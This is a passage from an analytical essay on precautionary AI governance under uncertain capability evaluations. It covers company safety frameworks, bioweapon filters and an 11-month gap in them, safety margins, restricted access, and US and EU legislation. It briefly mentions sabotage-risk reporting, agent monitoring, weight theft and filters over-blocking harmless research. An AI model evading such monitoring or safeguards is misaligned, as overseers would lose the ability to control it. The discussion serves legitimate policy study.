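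Manson also worries that Steel's approach counts the same caution two or three times, because scientists, regulators and the rule they apply would all favour precaution. This could easily happen with AI. Suppose the true expected harm is 25, so safeguards costing 50 are not worthwhile. If evaluators double the probability to be safe and the developer doubles the harm, the estimate rises to 100. If a regulator then requires safeguards whenever the expected harm reaches half their cost, that estimate is four times the threshold of 25. Evaluators can avoid this by reporting their best estimate and leaving any extra caution to the final decision, where everyone can see it.

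Safeguards may also avert less harm than they seem to. With a harm of 3,000 and a 2.5% chance of danger, safeguards costing 50 have to prevent at least 67% of the harm to be worthwhile. If half the attackers could get the same help from a rival's model, even perfect safeguards would not reach that figure. But if every developer reasoned this way, none would adopt safeguards, and attackers could use any model. Rules for all developers could make the same safeguards worthwhile.

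According to Manson, Steel finds many historical cases in which too little precaution caused severe harm, but relatively few in which too much precaution delayed or prevented useful technologies. This comparison supports precaution, but it probably undercounts the harm done by delay, because nobody can identify the people who would have benefited from an invention that never appeared, as doctors can identify asbestos victims.

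### The evidence dilemma

Lawmakers face the same problem on a larger scale, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Acting before there is good evidence may lock in measures that don't work or do harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious dangers. The dilemma is especially hard for AI because models improve from month to month, while major laws usually take years, and because developers have much of the relevant information.

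The debate over AI laws suggests that the weak version of the precautionary principle is not trivial, although critics often call it that because no reasonable person demands complete certainty. In 2024, Zoe Lofgren and other members of the US Congress opposed a California AI safety bill, SB 1047, partly on the ground that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models cause mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, calling for an approach based on empirical evidence. These opponents did not demand certainty, but a demand for evidence of the harm itself is almost as hard to meet when nobody has yet caused that harm.

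More moderate defenders of evidence-based AI policy ask for strong evidence only before strong measures. Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued in 2024 that if policymakers want "highly committal" policy, the risks should meet a high evidentiary standard. The investor Martin Casado wants regulators to understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of existing computer systems, before they create new rules. It is reasonable to measure marginal risk, and uplift studies try to do so. But if regulators must wait until they fully understand it, any uncertainty that remains after these studies could delay them indefinitely.

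Casper and colleagues object that the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose, and researchers study what is easy to measure. Unprecedented harms also leave no evidence until they happen. They cite the Challenger space shuttle, which flew successfully nine times before breaking apart on its tenth launch in 1986. Statistically, nine successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%.

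Casper and colleagues also point out that tobacco and fossil-fuel interests used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. This is a good reason to check who is asking for more evidence and what would satisfy them, but it doesn't show that any particular request is wrong. Casper and colleagues warn against treating everyone who favours evidence-based policy as one group.

Their main proposal is to distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. A ban on releasing a certain kind of model is substantive, while requirements to register models, assess risks, allow independent assessments or report incidents are process regulation. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they consider it a reason to adopt process rules, because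 those rules produce the missing evidence.

This is less opposed to Bommasani's position than the dispute suggests. In the worked example, a ban that cost 500 would make sense only if the chance of danger were above 50%, so it would need strong evidence. A reporting rule is more like a new test. If it cost 1 and gave regulators information as useful as that from the new method that halved the blind spot, it would save 9.5 when the harm is 1,000, without anyone first having to show that a model is dangerous.

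Critics might reply that the rules would be burdensome or would lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues answer that large developers have already promised to do much of this work, and that policymakers would adopt stricter rules only if the new evidence persuaded them. The first answer is less reassuring for small developers, who have made no such promises and have fewer staff. Exempting developers below a certain level of spending or computing power would help, although both are imperfect measures of danger.

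Process rules also do little to protect anyone in the short term. An incident report may improve the next decision, but it won't stop someone from misusing a dangerous model today. A developer that must decide this month still has to weigh the drawbacks of safeguards against the expected harm of going without them. Unlike a legislature, it can loosen a filter on a hosted model within days if better tests show that the filter was unnecessary.

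## How company frameworks and laws treat an unsettled result

Companies and lawmakers have to decide in advance what happens when tests don't settle whether a model has a dangerous capability. Some rules require the developer to apply protections unless it can rule the capability out, while others require them only once someone has shown that the model has it. The two kinds of rule lead to different outcomes only when the test results are unclear.

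Suppose evaluators test 1,000 models for a dangerous capability that 200 of them have. They find it in 100 of those 200, wrongly rule it out in 10, and reach no conclusion about the other 90. Of the 800 models without the capability, they rule it out in 500 and reach no conclusion about 300.

| Rule | Models with protections | Dangerous models without protections |
|---|---|---|
| Protect unless ruled out | 490 | 10 |
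| Protect only once shown | 100 | 100 |

The stricter rule adds protections to 390 models, 300 of which don't need them. If protections cost 50 units per model and are fully effective, the rule is worthwhile when an unprotected dangerous model does more than about 217 units of harm, a little over four times the cost of protecting it.

Each rule also gives developers a bad incentive. If protections apply only once a dangerous capability is proven, a developer can avoid them by not testing thoroughly. If protections apply unless the capability is ruled out, the developer benefits from choosing tests that its model will fail. The second, stricter rule therefore needs a standard for what counts as ruling a capability out, preferably applied by someone other than the developer.

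### What the companies promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, used to put the burden of proof on the company. From October 2024, it required "an affirmative case" that a model was far enough from each capability threshold. Under version 2.2, which applied in May 2025, Anthropic could release a model without stronger protections only if it met that standard, so a model with an unsettled result needed those protections.

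Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026, and the policy is now at version 3.4. It still puts the burden of proof on developers, but mostly as a recommendation to the whole industry. For known chemical and biological weapons, a developer "should make a strong argument" that its model won't make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic promises to maintain its existing protections against this threat, but says it "cannot commit" to following all of the recommendations alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

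Anthropic's burden of proof depends on its rivals. If the company is clearly in the lead, or if all its competitors can make strong safety arguments, it promises to delay a highly capable model until it has such an argument. The promise doesn't apply in a close race with less careful rivals, although Anthropic says it might still pause.

OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model at its High level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the framework doesn't set a level of assurance, so it isn't much of a commitment. A developer could add safeguards after every unsettled result without showing that the safeguards work.

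A developer can also respond to an unsettled result by publishing a report on the model's risks. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold at the time for automated AI research. But Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgements than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, similar to the one that a crossing would have required. Such a report takes relatively little work and can reveal weak arguments, but it doesn't restrict what the model can do.

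### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, including filters that block a narrow class of help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic called the decision precautionary. In *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), the company wrote that it could "no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with basic scientific training to develop such weapons.

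The main evidence of uplift came from planning exercises. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, using either the internet alone or the internet and a Claude model without safeguards. Biodefence experts gave much higher scores to the plans written with Claude 4 models, particularly Opus 4, and found substantially fewer critical failures in them.

Anthropic had also run a laboratory trial in 2024, with an earlier model and eight participants, and found no uplift. The trial was weak evidence in either direction because the procedures were fairly basic and the participants who had only the internet did surprisingly well, which left little room for the model to help.

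The much larger Active Site trial later included Opus 4 among the models it tested. Its results indicated that a large absolute effect on novices was unlikely, but could not rule out a doubling of their success rate. This weakens the case that Opus 4 was dangerous when used by a novice. It weakens Anthropic's claim less, because that claim was only about what the evidence could rule out.

### ChatGPT agent, July 2025

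OpenAI made a similar decision two months later about ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. In June, it had described the safeguards it was preparing as its models approached the High threshold for biology. When it launched the agent in July, it said in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It still treated the model as having High capability in biology and applied the corresponding safeguards, including refusal training and automated monitoring of conversations.

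Later evidence does not settle this decision either. Participants in the Active Site trial could use other OpenAI models from the same summer, so the trial supports the same limited conclusion about ChatGPT agent, but less directly.

The two companies' phrases, "cannot rule out" and "no definitive evidence", could each describe a 3% chance that the model is dangerous or a 60% chance. Readers can't tell from either phrase how close the decision was or what would have reversed it. A probability range, even a wide one, would have been more useful.

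In August 2026, OpenAI used the phrase "cannot rule out" again, this time about Astra's hacking ability. In this case it could settle the question within weeks, because testers could have the model attack real software.

### Treating models as having CB-1 capability

Anthropic has continued to treat its most capable models as having crossed CB-1, its threshold for help with known weapons, without claiming to have shown that they have. In June 2026, Anthropic said its results for Mythos 5 were consistent with the model giving specific information that would save even experts substantial time. That is worrying, but it doesn't establish that someone with an undergraduate degree could make such a weapon with the model's help.

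Anthropic notes that it may analyse a threshold in less detail when it already has the necessary safeguards, because whether a model has reached the threshold is then "less load-bearing". This saves evaluators' time, but it can also remove the incentive to do the research that would show whether the safeguards are still needed.

In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of Claude "could support biological weapons development". This supports monitoring what users do. It is weaker evidence about CB-1, because CB-1 concerns people with only basic training, and it doesn't show how much the model would have helped.

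### The 11-month gap in Anthropic's filters

The protections Anthropic introduced with Opus 4 did not cover everyone. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports, based on the company's August Risk Report, that the biology filters did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on Claude's answers. Outside vendors had vetted the about 50,000 people with access, but many of the vendors' checks could not have stopped even the kind of attacker CB-1 describes.

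An internal setting had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody could notice the problem from the usual records. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search the transcripts, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and another 378 came from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

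This is fairly reassuring about the 62. But finding no problems in a sample of 30 means that up to about 34 of the 378 could still be problem cases, at 95% confidence. Those transcripts also deserve attention because Anthropic acknowledged that an attacker could probably have got a red-teaming job at a vendor before April 2026. The share of harmful conversations that Sonnet 5 missed is unknown.

Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, but it raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low". It also concluded that other similar problems were more likely than it had thought. A developer that relies on safeguards because it can't settle the capability question needs to test those safeguards, including every exemption from them, as thoroughly as the model.

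### Safety margins and repeat testing

With a safety margin, protections apply before a model reaches the threshold. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) uses "alert thresholds" for this purpose, which flag a model that might reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests. The right size for a margin depends on how fast models improve and how often evaluators test them.

For example, suppose a developer is concerned about models with a time horizon of 160 hours, and that horizons double every 3.6 months, the recent rate. To avoid a crossing between tests, it would need to apply protections at these levels:

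| Time between tests | Growth before the next test | Apply protections at |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 132 hours |
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 90 hours |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 50 hours |

These margins allow only for growth. The developer would need a wider one to cover poor elicitation and random error.

Anthropic's original policy called for a sixfold buffer in "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms. The company later found that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish the buffer, and that it could not confidently predict one with its methods. In October 2024 it replaced the numerical buffer with informal estimates.

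The sixfold buffer would also have become less protective if progress accelerated. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, an illustrative rate in Anthropic's current policy, the buffer lasts about ten months, and if the pace of progress doubles, it lasts about five. In the same 2024 revision, Anthropic extended the maximum interval between full evaluations from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led its teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones. The change was reasonable, but a longer interval calls for a larger buffer.

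Margins and repeat testing suit uncertainty caused by a lack of study, when evaluators have a working scale and need to allow for known errors or changes since the last test. They help much less with residual uncertainty, because a blind spot in the tests can let a dangerous model score low enough to satisfy any margin. Developers also can't calculate how far a model is below a threshold that has no numerical scale, such as CB-2.

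### Restricted access and its cost to research

When the uncertainty will last, a developer can limit who can use the capability in question. Anthropic did this with the model behind Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even though it judged the model to fall short of CB-2. It added filters on advanced biology to the public version and planned a trusted-access programme for vetted researchers. If a request triggers a filter in Anthropic's apps, a weaker Opus model answers instead. Software that connects directly to the model gets a refusal unless the software's developer has set up a fallback.

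Anthropic can adjust these filters without retraining the model, so the precaution is easy to reverse. It chose to launch with broad, robust filters and make them more precise later. This allowed an earlier release, but the filters blocked some researchers' harmless questions in the meantime.

Even an accurate filter can block many more honest users than attackers. Suppose that 100 of 10 million biology conversations are malicious, and that a filter blocks 95% of the malicious ones and 1% of the rest. It stops 95 malicious conversations and about 100,000 harmless ones. That may be acceptable if most of the honest users get a slightly worse answer from another model, but the harm could be large if they are scientists who need the strongest model to design a vaccine.

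Trusted access reduces this burden, but unevenly, because a well-known institute can probably pass vetting more easily than a student or a small laboratory. Vetting can also fail. The Next Web reports that in April 2026 a few contractors had obtained a key to models outside their assigned work. They had access to Mythos Preview, without its biology filters, for about two weeks.

When OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, it began monitoring all the model's work as an agent, including during training and evaluation. Constantin estimated that this required about 20% more computing. That is a modest increase for a few weeks while testers finish their work, but if the monitoring becomes permanent, the company has a strong reason to look for a method that uses less computing.

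Restrictions on access also don't protect against every attacker. Anthropic thinks a highly capable state could have "a significant chance" of gaining access to Mythos 5's unguarded biological abilities if it made a determined attempt, for example by stealing the weights, which filters on the public version would not prevent.

### When to lift a precaution

A developer that adopts a precaution because of uncertainty should say what would end it. Anthropic's policy has no such condition for CB-1. Anthropic promises protections that are "equally or more robust" over time, which rules out weakening them. One of its other promises, which is conditional, does have an end condition, but it concerns competition. If Anthropic delays a model because the company is in the lead, it can end the delay when it no longer believes the lead is significant, even if the evidence about the model hasn't changed.

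Anthropic could make removing its CB-1 filters conditional on evidence, but this would be expensive. It could promise to remove the filters from a model if a laboratory trial showed that the model raised novices' success rate by no more than three percentage points. Suppose that 6.6% of people succeed without the model, as in the Active Site trial, and that the model makes no difference. The trial would then need about 530 people per group for the upper end of a typical 95% interval for the difference to be three points. That is about seven times the size of the Active Site groups, and Anthropic would probably have replaced the model before the results arrived.

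The best condition for lifting a precaution depends on why the result is uncertain. If the question has not been studied enough, the developer can name the missing test, set a date for it, and say which result would lift the precaution.

A fixed end date is a poor choice for a precaution adopted because of residual uncertainty, since the evidence may be no better by then. The developer could instead commit to reviewing the precaution when a new kind of evidence appears, such as a laboratory trial with current models. It could also lift the precaution if the world became safer. For example, the same model might add much less risk if every DNA-synthesis company screened its orders well.

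Anthropic's latest precaution has a much vaguer condition. In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) reported on November 30 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. Outsiders will find it hard to judge when the measures have caught up unless Anthropic specifies them.

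### California, New York, Illinois and the European Union

State laws in the United States mostly let developers decide how to handle unsettled results. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes their thresholds for dangerous capabilities. It doesn't set the thresholds or prescribe what to do when tests are inconclusive. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will also require published frameworks, and developers will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*).

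Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to Morrison Foerster (2026) in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Audits could expose a company that breaks its own rules. But if a company's framework has no rule for unsettled results, an auditor checking compliance with that framework would have no standard for judging how the company handled them.

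Companies may also keep their legal commitments separate from their voluntary ones. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for legal compliance, says that the company's Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and may go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic also puts statutory definitions in a separate document. A cautious promise in a voluntary framework may therefore not be legally binding.

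The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) deals with uncertainty most directly. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, and to include a safety margin in that judgement. The margin must allow for weak elicitation, improvements in the model after testing, and safeguards that work less well than expected. The developer therefore bears the burden of proof, but also chooses the size of the margin.

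### Bills in the US Congress

The federal proposals differ more sharply over what should happen when an evaluation is inconclusive. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises one that would require the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to test models before release. The centre could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. An unfinished evaluation would therefore have the same effect as one that found no dangerous capabilities. The slowest tests, such as expert red teaming and human trials, would be the most likely to miss the deadline, yet they often provide evidence that quicker tests can't.

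*Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the Ban Superintelligence Act, by contrast, would require companies to get a permit from a new federal department to work on "advanced" AI, a term the department would define. Officials who couldn't reach a verdict could withhold the permit. This would protect against more of the dangerous models with unsettled results, but it would also hold back the safe ones, which are the majority in the example above.

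Anthropic circulated its own AI safety bill, which Politico published in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. In September, Stan (2026) had reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators wanted both a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models.

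The standard in Anthropic's draft would be nearly impossible to meet when the uncertainty is residual. In the earlier worked example, a 2.5% chance that a model was dangerous justified safeguards because the possible harm was so large, but no court would call a 2.5% chance an imminent catastrophe. Even proof of the capability might not meet the standard. OpenAI showed that Astra could break into hardened systems, but that doesn't prove anyone was about to use it to cause a disaster.

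A good argument for involving a court is that blocking a model is a drastic step, and officials could misuse the power to punish a company or favour its rivals. But a law doesn't have to set the same standard of proof for every measure. It could let the government order more tests or a short delay when it has reasonable grounds for concern, and require much stronger evidence for a long ban.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked for more than the draft bill would provide. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported in June that he wanted mandatory testing for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed legislation that would combine risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, and limits on the speed of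 development. Under this proposal, the government could block risky training, and companies would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described a "chilly reception" for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios (2026) in *AI leaders beg*, meaning that established companies want rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. This is a reasonable concern about fixed costs such as audits and embedded evaluators, and lawmakers could reduce it by applying the rules only to the largest developers. Even if the charge is true, the rules could still make AI safer.

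OpenAI made a related proposal on November 30. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises it as requiring developers to show that their safeguards are adequate at each new threshold before continuing. The proposal puts the burden of proof on developers but does not specify the exact threshold or what a developer would have to do to pass.

An advantage of Amodei's waiting period is that it applies without anyone having to prove anything about a model first. How much evaluators could learn in that time depends on the hazard. OpenAI settled the question of Astra's hacking ability in 25 days, so 60 to 90 days could be enough for many questions about hacking. A laboratory trial like Active Site's takes far longer. For biology, evaluators would have time to finish the planned tests and check the safeguards, but the company would probably still have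 to decide without knowing how much the model helps a novice in a laboratory.
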